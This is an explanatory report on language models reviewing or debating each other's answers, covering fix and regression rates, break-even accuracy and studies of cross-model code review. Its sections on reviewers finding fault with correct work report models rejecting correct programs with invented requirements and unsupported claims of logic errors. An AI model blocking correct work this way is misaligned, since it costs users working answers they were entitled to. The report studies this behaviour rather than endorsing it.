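# Cross-model critique and debate between language models: when it makes answers more accurate, and how it fails

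## What cross-model critique and debate are

In cross-model critique, one language model checks an answer that a different language model wrote. In debate, two or more models exchange arguments about an answer before it becomes final. Both methods give the models more text to read before the final answer, without retraining them. People use these methods to get more accurate answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and factual questions, but they require extra model calls.

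In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a word problem about a party. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. She has invited 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. How much will she spend? GPT-3.5 answered $18. It subtracted the four no-shows from the guest list, leaving 12 friends, and then multiplied by 0.75 to get 9 bags. But the 0.75 already allowed for the no-shows, so the model had subtracted them twice.

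The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 to review its answer and find problems with it. It replied that it had made a mistake, multiplied 16 by three quarters, and got 12 bags and $24. Asked for an improved answer, it gave $24 again, which is right. (Oddly, the criticism itself was off. GPT-3.5 blamed the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which came straight from the question. The new calculation was correct all the same.)

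Here, GPT-3.5 both answered the question and critiqued the answer. In a cross-model version, a second model would read the question and the $18 answer and point out the double subtraction. The first model would then redo the calculation or defend it, and its answer after that reply would be final.

In this report, the *writer* is the model that produces an answer, and the *reviewer* is the model that comments on that answer or rewrites it. When one model does both, this is *same-model review*, even if the review happens in a new conversation. A *round* is one exchange in which each participant can respond to the others.

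Review can turn a wrong answer into a right one, called a *fix*, as in the gift bags example, or a right answer into a wrong one, called a *regression*. A review method raises accuracy only if it produces more fixes than regressions. Huang and colleagues also give an example of a regression, in which GPT-3.5 had to calculate how much Terry spends in 30 days if he eats 2 yogurts a day and they cost $5 for 4. It correctly answered $75. When the researchers asked it to find problems with that answer, its response described a nonexistent mistake and gave a wrong answer.

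### The three arrangements

**Writer and reviewer.** This is the usual arrangement in programming. A set of lecture slides, UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, lays out a fairly strict version. In the slides' example, a coding agent has repaired a cache (a store of earlier results) that was leaking data between customers. The steps are:

1. The reviewer receives written instructions, including what counts as acceptable work, and a recorded copy of the change. It may read the rest of the code but not edit it. It does not receive the writer's own explanation of the bug, because that explanation could anchor its judgment.
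2. The reviewer returns numbered findings. Each one gives a location, a claim about what is wrong, the action required and a level of severity.
3. The writer answers every finding exactly once. It can make the change, push back with a reason, investigate further or simply acknowledge a minor point.
4. In the next round the reviewer checks the reasons the writer gave. The number of rounds has a cap, and if a serious finding is still in dispute at the cap, a person decides.

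In step 3, the writer replies to the reviewer. One of the reviewer's findings is that no test covers two customers who share the same user number. The writer disagrees, saying that there is such a test at a specific line and that it fails when run against the old code. The reviewer can check that line.

In other versions, the writer does not reply to the reviewer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave the reviewer a programming problem and the writer's draft. The reviewer could not run the code. It returned either the draft, if it looked correct, or a corrected version, and that program was the final answer. Skipping the reply saves a model call, but a reviewer's mistake goes directly into the answer.

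Designs also differ in what the reviewer sees. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers in the original conversation with reviewers in a fresh session, and gave some of them the original request along with the work and others the work alone. A reviewer without the request has to judge the work on its own merits and cannot directly check whether the writer did what the user wanted. Song points out that if a study changes the reviewer model and the reviewer's information at the same time, we cannot tell from the result which change mattered.

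In **peer debate**, no model has a special role. Several models answer the same question separately, then each reads the others' answers, usually with the reasoning behind them, and answers again for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose three models answer the gift-bag question with $18, $24 and $24. In the next round, the first model may correct its double subtraction after reading the other two solutions, or one of the others may be persuaded by the $18 argument and switch to it. Each model can change only its own answer. If they still disagree at the end, the final answer is usually the most common one.

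In **judged debate**, the debaters do not have to agree, and they are usually assigned their sides. One model argues that Christina will spend $24 and another that she will spend $18. They respond to each other's arguments for a set number of rounds, and then a *judge*, a model or person who has read the arguments, picks an answer. In many experiments the judge knows less than the debaters, for instance because only the debaters have read the text that the question is about. The theory of judged debate concerns whether such a judge can still decide well.

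| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who may change the answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer and reviewer | The reviewer sees the writer's answer and usually the question; the writer sees the comments, if it gets to reply | The writer, or in some designs the reviewer | Whoever produces the last version, or a person if they cannot agree |
| Peer debate | Every model sees the question and, after the first answers, what the others wrote | Each model, but only its own answer | Usually a count of the final answers |
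| Judged debate | The debaters see the question, any source text and each other's arguments; the judge sees the arguments and often not the source text | Nobody; the debaters argue for fixed positions | The judge |

### Why people turned to a second model

A second model seems unnecessary if the first can spot its own mistakes. Earlier in 2023, several research groups had reported that models improved their answers when asked to reconsider them. That October, Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, examined how those studies had obtained their gains.

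In two of the studies, the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop the model from revising. The model therefore could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and its accuracy could not fall. When Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. But a user who already had the correct answers would not need the model.

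Huang and colleagues then repeated the test without the answer key. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. Accuracy fell. GPT-4 went from 95.5% on GSM8K to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, and the researchers think asking for a review pushed the model to pick a different one. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K over two rounds.

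The diagnosis was that these models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct, although they could sometimes fix a wrong answer, as the runs with the answer key show.

The result is a bit less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the GSM8K questions, so its drop of 6.5 points comes to 13 questions. The wording of the request also mattered. "Find problems with your answer" suggests that there are some. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. Still, none of the three wordings they tried on GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy on either test.

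These earlier results should not be read as a description of current models. In 2026 Xiang and colleagues had two newer models review their own drafts on 116 programming problems, without running any code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 71.6% to 84.5% correct, fixing 21 answers and breaking 6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 91.4%, fixing 3 and breaking 3. The tasks and instructions differ from those used in 2023, so the comparison is loose, but the results show that same-model review does not always hurt. Training may be part of the reason. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey published between 2023 and 2026, lists large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) among the things that make self-correction work.

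In 2023, though, the natural conclusion was that a model needed outside help. Huang and colleagues had tested models working alone, and they counted comments from other models as outside feedback, along with comments from people and results from tools such as calculators. Their finding therefore did not rule out help from a second model. The UT Austin slides give the current case for using one. A model that rechecks its own work starts from its own diagnosis of the problem and tends to drift toward approval. A fresh session with the same model might fix this, but it would still miss the same errors because it has the same blind spots. Only a different model with different blind spots could catch them.

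### The first peer-debate experiment

Researchers had begun to test debate some months before Huang and colleagues published their paper. In the founding experiment, reported in May 2023 in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of ChatGPT answered a question separately, read each other's answers and revised their own over two rounds. The six tasks covered arithmetic, grade-school math, chess and factual knowledge.

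On arithmetic, a single model answering once got 67.0% right, and the three debating copies got 81.8%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, a difference of eight correct answers on the 100 problems tested.

Most of this was debate between copies of one model, so it gives little evidence of what a different model contributes. The researchers also ran one small trial with two different models, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, on 20 math problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and together they solved 17 by debating. With so few problems, a gain of three could easily be luck.

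Du and colleagues also distinguish their method from an older proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which humans judge the debate. Du and colleagues' method has no judge, and the models are supposed to reach a common answer by reading each other's responses.

Huang and colleagues later questioned what had caused the gain. They repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same prompts, again using three copies of the model and two rounds, but on all 1,319 problems in the test set. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0%, but they disputed that the models were correcting each other. The procedure collects several answers to one question and settles on one that they share, which a majority vote among independent answers also does without any discussion. They therefore attributed the gain to consistency across answers. To show that debate itself helps, a study would have to separate the effect of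 the arguments from the effect of having several answers to choose from.

### Present use

By 2026 cross-model review had moved from experiments into ordinary software, mainly coding tools. According to Vaughan (2026), in *codex-plugin-cc*, OpenAI released a plugin on March 30, 2026, that brings its coding agent Codex into Claude Code, Anthropic's competing tool. Claude does the work, and Codex can review it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code*, users can ask for a standard review or an "adversarial" one that targets weaknesses and design decisions. They can also turn on a gate that stops Claude Code from finalizing a change until Codex has reviewed it.

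GitHub has built the same idea into its command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI. The documentation, *About the rubber duck agent*, describes a critic that runs on a different model from the one doing the work. The main agent can give the critic a plan, a design, finished code or tests to check for blind spots and design flaws. Since May 2026 the pairing has worked in both directions, so Claude can review sessions that run on a GPT model, and GPT-5.5 can review sessions that run on Claude (GitHub, 2026).

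Outside programming, Microsoft uses a similar step in Researcher, an agent that writes research reports. In its Critique mode, a GPT model writes the report and Claude reviews it before the user sees it. Researcher also has a mode called Model Council, in which GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question and a summary lists where the reports agree and differ. Model Council is neither review nor debate in the sense used here, because neither model responds to the other and the user chooses between the reports.

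## When a review corrects answers and when it damages them

Suppose a writer gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a reviewer fixes half of the wrong answers it sees but breaks one in ten of the right ones. The reviewer fixes 10 answers and breaks 8, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If the same reviewer checks a writer that gets 90 questions right, it fixes 5 answers and breaks 9, so accuracy falls to 86%. The reviewer is no worse than before, but it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break.

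To put this generally, let *a* be the writer's accuracy. Let *f* be the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *r* the regression rate, the share of right answers that it breaks. The right answers at the end are the ones that survived the review plus the ones it repaired:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Review helps if this is more than *a*, which means that (1 − *a*)*f* has to be larger than *ar*. Solving for *a* gives

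*a* < *f* / (*f* + *r*)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. In the example it is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, so the writer at 80% gained and the writer at 90% lost. The condition quickly becomes harder to meet as writers improve. If a writer is right 95% of the time, the fix rate has to be more than 19 times the regression rate for review to raise accuracy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same equation for models that reconsider their own answers, and measured both rates on eleven models. When the researchers asked the GSM8K questions again, Meta's Llama 3 8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, while GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2%. But Llama's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama fixed a larger share of its errors (44.9% against 23.9%), but it also had more errors to fix. A model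 that started at 71% and had GPT-4 Turbo's two rates would have gained almost five points.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 reviewing each other

This applies well to the programming experiment by Xiang and colleagues, because they counted fixes and regressions separately. They used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. All the problems came out after the two models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorized the solutions. Both reviewers saw the same drafts.

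| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Final accuracy | Break-even accuracy | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | | | 71.6% | | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% | 93% | $0.44 | 112 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% | 90% | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | | | 91.4% | | $0.23 | 86 s |
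| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% | 71% | $0.38 | 118 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91% | $0.39 | 136 s |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, it fixed 79% of the wrong ones and made 6% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, the break-even accuracy, above which a review does more harm than good, is about 93%. GPT-5.5's drafts were 71.6% accurate, and the review added 18.1 points. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 30% of the wrong ones and made 12% of the right ones wrong, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 71%. Claude's drafts were already 91.4% accurate, and the review lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

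Only ten of Claude's drafts were wrong, so the 30% is a rough estimate. One more fix would have raised it to 40% and the break-even point to 77%. That is still well below 91.4%, so the conclusion for this pair does not depend on a single problem.

The 93% break-even point depends on the writer and the set of questions as well as the reviewer. Claude alone scores 91.4%, so a 93% break-even point would suggest a small gain from having Claude review its own work, but there was none. Claude fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's errors but only 30% of its own. A stronger writer presumably leaves harder errors behind, and a model that overlooked a bug while writing may well overlook it again. If the writer changes, both rates therefore need to be measured again.

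Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude already does much of the checking before it finishes a draft. Consistent with this, Claude took 86 seconds per problem and GPT-5.5 took 39. If they are right, reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts helps because GPT-5.5 stops earlier. These reviews were also fairly cheap, at about $1.40 per additional problem solved when Claude did the reviewing and about $0.95 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts.

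After correction for multiple comparisons, both gains for GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and Claude's loss was barely significant (p = 0.046). The difference between the two cross-model orderings, 89.7% against 82.8%, was not significant. So there is decent evidence that Claude improved GPT-5.5's drafts and that GPT-5.5 damaged Claude's, but much weaker evidence that one ordering is better than the other.

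### Editing and rewriting

The researchers read individual cases and concluded that a review helps when it fixes a small flaw in a sound draft and does harm when it discards a working one. In their clearest example, a problem about medians in a sliding window, Claude's draft kept the numbers in a sorted list and passed the tests. GPT-5.5 replaced it with a program that used a heap instead, which failed.

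This is plausible, but it does not fit the six cases they describe very well. Two of the three regressions were small edits. One removed a check that protected an edge case, and the other changed how the program counted optional digits. One of the three fixes was a complete replacement, in which GPT-5.5 swapped Claude's faulty counting method for a new algorithm. In another, Claude only removed formatting marks around GPT-5.5's program so that the grader could read it, which took no insight into the code. Their example of Claude editing lightly is actually a case of GPT-5.5 reviewing itself. They also say they did not count rewrites, so the idea is best treated as a hypothesis.

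The instructions may have encouraged rewriting, because the reviewer always had to return a complete program and look for inefficiencies as well as bugs. The change from a sorted list to a heap looks like one a programmer would make for speed. Xiang and colleagues propose first asking the reviewer whether to intervene, and asking for a program only if the answer is yes. Nobody knows yet how many of the 13 regressions that would have prevented. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, on short, self-contained programs. A reviewer that can run tests or works on a large codebase might have quite different fix and regression rates.

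### Finding fault with correct work

Models that review code often reject correct programs. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured this on more than 700 tasks from three standard collections of programming tasks. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read the requirement and one of the programs, then judged whether the program met the requirement without running any code.

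The researchers used three prompts of increasing length, asking for a yes or no, then for an explanation as well, and finally for a corrected program too whenever the answer was no. GPT-4o judged correct programs less accurately with the longer prompts. On HumanEval, one of the three collections, it rejected 26.2% of them when it gave only a yes or no, 58.5% when it also had to explain, and 73.2% when it had to explain and repair. It also accepted fewer buggy programs with the longer prompts, but there was little room to improve because it had accepted only 2.4% of those with the shortest one.

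These rates look even worse when the writer is usually right. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, GPT-4o at the yes-or-no rates would reject about 24 correct programs and about 10 buggy ones, so about 30% of its rejections would be justified. At the rates for the longest prompt, it would reject 66 correct programs along with the 10 buggy ones, and only 13% of its rejections would be justified.

The effect was smaller in other models. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate for correct programs rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 25.6% to 34.1%. The open model Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict, but many more when it also had to offer a repair. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that a short description can allow several sensible readings,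 so a model that rejects the official solution may just have chosen a different reading. But this can't easily explain a jump from 26% to 73%, since the programs and descriptions stayed the same.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2% the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Invented requirements made up 14.1%, wrong claims about boundary cases 13.2% and misreadings of the task 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare. This makes the problem harder, because the model that wrote the program can easily ignore a complaint about style, but an alleged logic error looks like something it should fix.

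A reviewer from another company can also raise false alarms because the two models know different things. Song collected 1,995 findings by cross-model reviewers that matched none of the errors planted in the work. In 136 of them the reviewer apparently flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent when it was merely unfamiliar. (Song sorted the findings by keyword and did not check the sorting by hand.)

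A false rejection becomes a regression only when someone acts on the objection and the new version is wrong. The writer may leave the answer unchanged, or the proposed repair may be a different program that does the same job. Rejection rates like GPT-4o's therefore measure how often a reviewer puts correct answers at risk, and the regression rate will usually be lower.

So could we simply tell the reviewer to be less critical? Yang and colleagues tried different wordings on Llama 3 8B, and found that prompts which raised one rate tended to raise the other. On GSM8K:

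| Prompt | Fix rate | Regression rate | Accuracy afterwards, from 71.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 44.9% | 8.3% | 78.1% |
| Encourage confidence in the answer | 32.9% | 6.5% | 75.9% |
| Ask the model to find errors | 47.9% | 22.3% | 69.1% |

The last column for the second and third prompts follows from the formula. Asking the model to look for errors raised the fix rate by three points but almost tripled the regression rate, so a net gain of seven points became a net loss of two. Encouraging confidence prevented some regressions but also too many fixes. Changing the prompt's wording doesn't seem to avoid this trade-off, but further training improved both rates at once.

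Running the code, where possible, is a more promising way to avoid rejecting correct programs. Jin and Chen built a filter that tests the reviewer's proposed repair alongside the original program. If the original passes, the filter overturns the rejection, whether or not the repair also passes. If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the reviewer is given the failed tests and up to two more tries. Across the five models, the average share of correct HumanEval programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. The share of buggy programs accepted rose slightly, from zero to 1.8% for GPT-4o.

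These numbers are inflated because the filter used the benchmark's own tests, along with extra ones GPT-4o wrote from the description. It therefore had part of the answer key, as in the early self-correction studies. A programmer with weaker tests would see a smaller benefit. On QuixBugs, whose tests are rather thin, several models accepted 2.5 points more buggy programs with the filter than without it.

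### When the reviewer is simply the better model

In the comparison of Claude and GPT-5.5, Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems. No arrangement with a reviewer did better, and only Claude reviewing itself matched it, at 72% higher cost. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts solved 89.7% and took $0.44 and 112 seconds per problem. Someone with access to both models would have solved more problems for about half the money by using Claude alone.

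This matters for what the 18.1-point gain means. Imagine a reviewer that ignores the draft completely, solves the problem on its own and hands in the result. It would still produce fixes, on the problems where it succeeds and the writer failed, and regressions on the problems where it is the other way round. The final accuracy would just be the reviewer's own. If Claude had treated GPT-5.5's drafts like this, we would expect it to end up at about 91.4%. It ended up slightly lower. The gain is therefore real, but it is no evidence that the draft was of any use, or that two models together know more than one. (GPT-5.5 evidently did use Claude's drafts, because otherwise it would have ended near its own 71.6% instead of at 82.8%.)

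Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the review's direction from that of the difference in ability. They cite earlier work on code repair in which the gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's programs. A tougher test is whether the pair is more accurate than the better model alone. The pair can pass this test only if the reviewer keeps some of the writer's correct answers to questions the reviewer would have got wrong by itself.

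Swapping which model drafts and which revises helps to show whether a gain comes from having a different model revise or from having a better reviser. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with a task in which a model had to write a passage of an exact length and keep certain words in it. A simple program checked each version and reported exactly what was still wrong, and the model had up to eight revisions. Starting from drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 84.6% of 240 cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% and Qwen in 17.1%. Llama was better at this sort of revision no matter which model had written the draft, but the first two figures alone could easily be misread as a benefit of having a different model revise. Hitting a word count is not the same as finding a right answer, but a study of answers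 that tests only one direction could be misread in the same way.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models solutions to math and science questions, half of them right and half wrong, and asked for a critique and a corrected solution. Averaged over eight tests, all six models scored 5 to 16 points above the 50% they started from. But four of the six scored higher when they answered the questions without seeing a solution first. GPT-4o scored 55.1% as a reviewer and 58.6% on its own, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 57.2% and 64.0%. The exceptions were Mistral Large and OpenAI's o1-mini; o1-mini scored 65.6% as a reviewer and 59.3% on its own.

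The drafts in that test were unusually hard to judge because the researchers took wrong solutions from the strongest model available and right ones from the weakest. They also adjusted the prompt and checked the outputs to discourage models from skipping the critique and writing a new solution, precautions that most studies of review do not take.

### A method with step-by-step criticism

In the experiments so far, either the model that criticized the work or the model that received the criticism rewrote it. A reviewer might add something beyond its own ability if it could only comment and a different model kept control of the answer. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) tested such a method and reported some very large gains.

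The writer sets out its solution in steps. The reviewer labels each step as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and corrects steps where needed. The writer then produces a new solution, keeping the steps that the reviewer approved, and the process repeats until the reviewer finds no more problems or the round limit is reached. Chen tested three pairs of different models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 competition math problems) and LiveCodeBench. The last column below gives the best score from runs limited to one, two, three or four rounds.

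| Test | Writer | Reviewer | Writer alone | Reviewer alone | Best with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | 79.2% | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B | 71.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | 71.5% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | 90.2% | 92.7% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B | 11.7% | 89.2% | 70.0% |
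| AIME 2025 | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | 11.7% | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Nemotron-3-Super | GLM-5.1 | 78.9% | 77.8% | 15.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B | 70.0% | 80.0% | 36.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | 70.0% | 60.0% | 41.2% |

In all nine cases the reviewer alone beat the pair, even though picking the best of four runs favors the method. In five of the nine, the writer alone also beat the pair. The writer that made large gains on AIME had scored 11.7%, and its reviewers could solve most of the problems themselves and were free to pass on corrections step by step. Such a pairing is useful if the weak model has to write the answer, but otherwise it would be simpler to ask the strong model directly.

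A better reviewer did not always improve the answers. Nemotron's score on the science questions fell 18 points when GLM-5.1 reviewed its answers, even though GLM-5.1 scored seven points higher than Nemotron on those questions. Chen reports a correlation of 0.90 between the reviewer's lead over the writer and the gain from review, but the eleven results in the paper that include both figures give only about 0.64, and the two AIME results with GPT-OSS 20B account for much of that. Chen does not report how many wrong answers review corrected or how many right answers it made wrong, so we cannot tell whether Nemotron's reviewer missed errors or led it to abandon right answers. The programming scores are so low that something other than bad advice may have caused them.

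The paper's biggest gain came on AIME, where accuracy rose from 26.7% to 90.0% when a high-effort GPT-5.4 Nano reviewed a low-effort one. However, a majority vote among five low-effort answers, without a reviewer, reached 88.9%, which casts doubt on the 26.7%. If a model is right on about a quarter of its attempts, five attempts will include two or more right answers on fewer than half of the problems, so a vote is unlikely to reach 88.9%. The starting score probably came from different settings or from answers that the grader could not read, and in that case much of the 63-point gain isn't due to criticism. Each of these results also comes from a single run.

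Song's experiment with planted errors included reviewers of different strength, and the results again depended more on the reviewer's ability than on whether it was a different model from the writer. Reviewers were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are correct. When reviewers saw only the work itself, GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, a fresh session of the model that had written the work scored 28.6%, and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.0%. Neither outside model differed significantly from the fresh session. Song says the study cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one.

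The same difficulty affects the best-known commercial figures. Microsoft tested Researcher, with Claude reviewing GPT's reports, on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, Researcher scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces two new multi-model capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher* adds that the improvement was largest in breadth and depth of analysis, followed by presentation and then factual accuracy. But the 7.0 points reflect every difference between Microsoft's and Perplexity's systems, so Claude's review could account for a large share of them or almost none.

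## Whether two models make different mistakes

Much of the benefit of cross-model review so far seems to come from having a better reviewer. The usual argument for a second model does not require it to be better:

1. A reviewer can catch an error only if it would not make the same error itself.
2. Different models make different errors.
3. So a different model will catch errors that the writer would miss in its own work.

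Taken literally, step 1 is false. GPT-3.5 corrected its own answer about the gift bags, and in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 wrong programs. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, and a model that works through a problem again may not repeat its mistake. But the argument still holds if a reviewer is merely less likely to catch the kinds of error it tends to make, which is plausible.

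Step 2 is a matter of degree, because two models rarely make exactly the same errors, but their errors aren't unrelated either. We therefore need to know how much they overlap. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the different model is roughly as good at reviewing as the writer. A reviewer that misses nearly everything is of little use, even if its blind spots are entirely different from the writer's.

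### What overlap costs

Suppose two reviewers check the same work and each misses a share *q* of the errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss *q*² of them. Usually, though, an error that gets past one reviewer is more likely to get past the other. Let *c* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is then

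*q*² + *c* · *q*(1 − *q*)

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *q* of errors. For each error, a reviewer scores 1 if it misses the error and 0 if it catches it. The share of errors that both miss is the average product of their scores. This equals the product of their average scores, *q*², plus the covariance, which is the correlation between the scores times the variance *q*(1 − *q*).

If two reviewers each miss half the errors, and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 25% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, this rises to 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 40%. Adding the second reviewer then lowers the share of missed errors from 50% to 40% instead of to 25%. More generally, a correlation of *c* removes a fraction *c* of the benefit of adding the second reviewer.

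Two reviewer models can have highly correlated misses without having learned the same weaknesses. Suppose half the errors are easy and each model misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each model misses 90%. If the misses are independent within each group, 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones get past both models, or 41% of all errors. The resulting correlation of 0.64 comes entirely from some errors being harder to spot.

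### An experiment with planted errors

Song measured how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, for 150 in total. Song ran ten kinds of review three times on each text, for 900 sessions. A program counted an error as found if one of the reviewer's findings was close enough to it in location and wording.

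In the first run, a fresh session of Claude found 56 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both saw only the work itself.

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh Claude session found it | 35 | 21 |
| Fresh Claude session missed it | 29 | 65 |

Of the 85 errors that at least one of the two models found, both found 35 (41.2%), so they found partly different errors. But both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

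Together the two reviews found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Claude sessions found 42.7%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons) and looks like good evidence for using a different model.

However, the two pairs were not equally matched. Claude's results varied a lot between runs: its fresh sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The 42.7% comes from the best of these runs plus one of the other two, so the second Claude review found at most 37 errors on its own, against GPT-5.4's 64. To allow for this, we need the version of the formula for unequal miss rates *q*₁ and *q*₂:

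*q*₁*q*₂ + *c* · √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) · *q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

By this formula, the correlation between the two Claude reviews was either 0.36 or 0.49, depending on which run was the second, somewhat higher than the 0.31 between Claude and GPT-5.4. If the second Claude review had found as many errors as GPT-5.4 did, with the same correlation, the two Claude reviews together would have found between 52% and 56%. Most of the 14-point gain therefore seems to come from GPT-5.4 finding more errors, and only a small part from its finding different ones.

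Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors, and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 10.3 points, so mixing models could have no benefit or a fairly large one.

The best evidence that the models differ comes from the tutorials. All six versions of cross-model review scored higher on them than all four versions of same-model review, with F1 between 30.1% and 42.1% against 17.4% to 24.5%. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model that did no better than Claude overall, beat it on the tutorials, which greater ability alone can't easily explain. On code, a fresh Claude session scored highest, at 40.7%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

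The whole experiment is limited because Claude planted the errors. The argument about blind spots is about errors that look right to the model that made them, but Claude presumably had the information to recognize the planted ones as wrong. A different model may have a bigger advantage in finding errors that a writer made by accident. The scoring was also rough, because a finding could earn credit for pointing to the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

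### A fresh conversation, a different model or a better model

Asking another company's model for a review usually changes three things at once. The reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, it is a different model, and it may be a better one. Starting a fresh conversation is the easiest of these changes to make because it doesn't require a second model.

Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested fresh conversations alone, using the same 150 planted errors. The user copies only the finished work into a new session and asks the same model to check it for factual errors, inconsistencies, omissions, passages a reader could misunderstand, and anything that wouldn't function in its intended setting. In the original conversation, the model's earlier decisions may anchor its judgment, and it may miss important details in a long history.

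There is also some evidence that models correct their own work less reliably. Song cites a 2026 study by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from outside. Tsui calls this a blind spot and puts its average rate at 64.5%. If this is right, a fresh session in which the work seems to come from outside could remove some blind spots without a change of model.

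The first version of Song's paper reported that a fresh session beat all three other forms of same-model review. Song later audited the records and found that, in one of the three runs of ordinary same-conversation review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song therefore could not confirm that the model had produced them. Without that run, the fresh session scored 28.6% and the original conversation 27.1%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.26). Including the run would have made it significant (p = 0.043).

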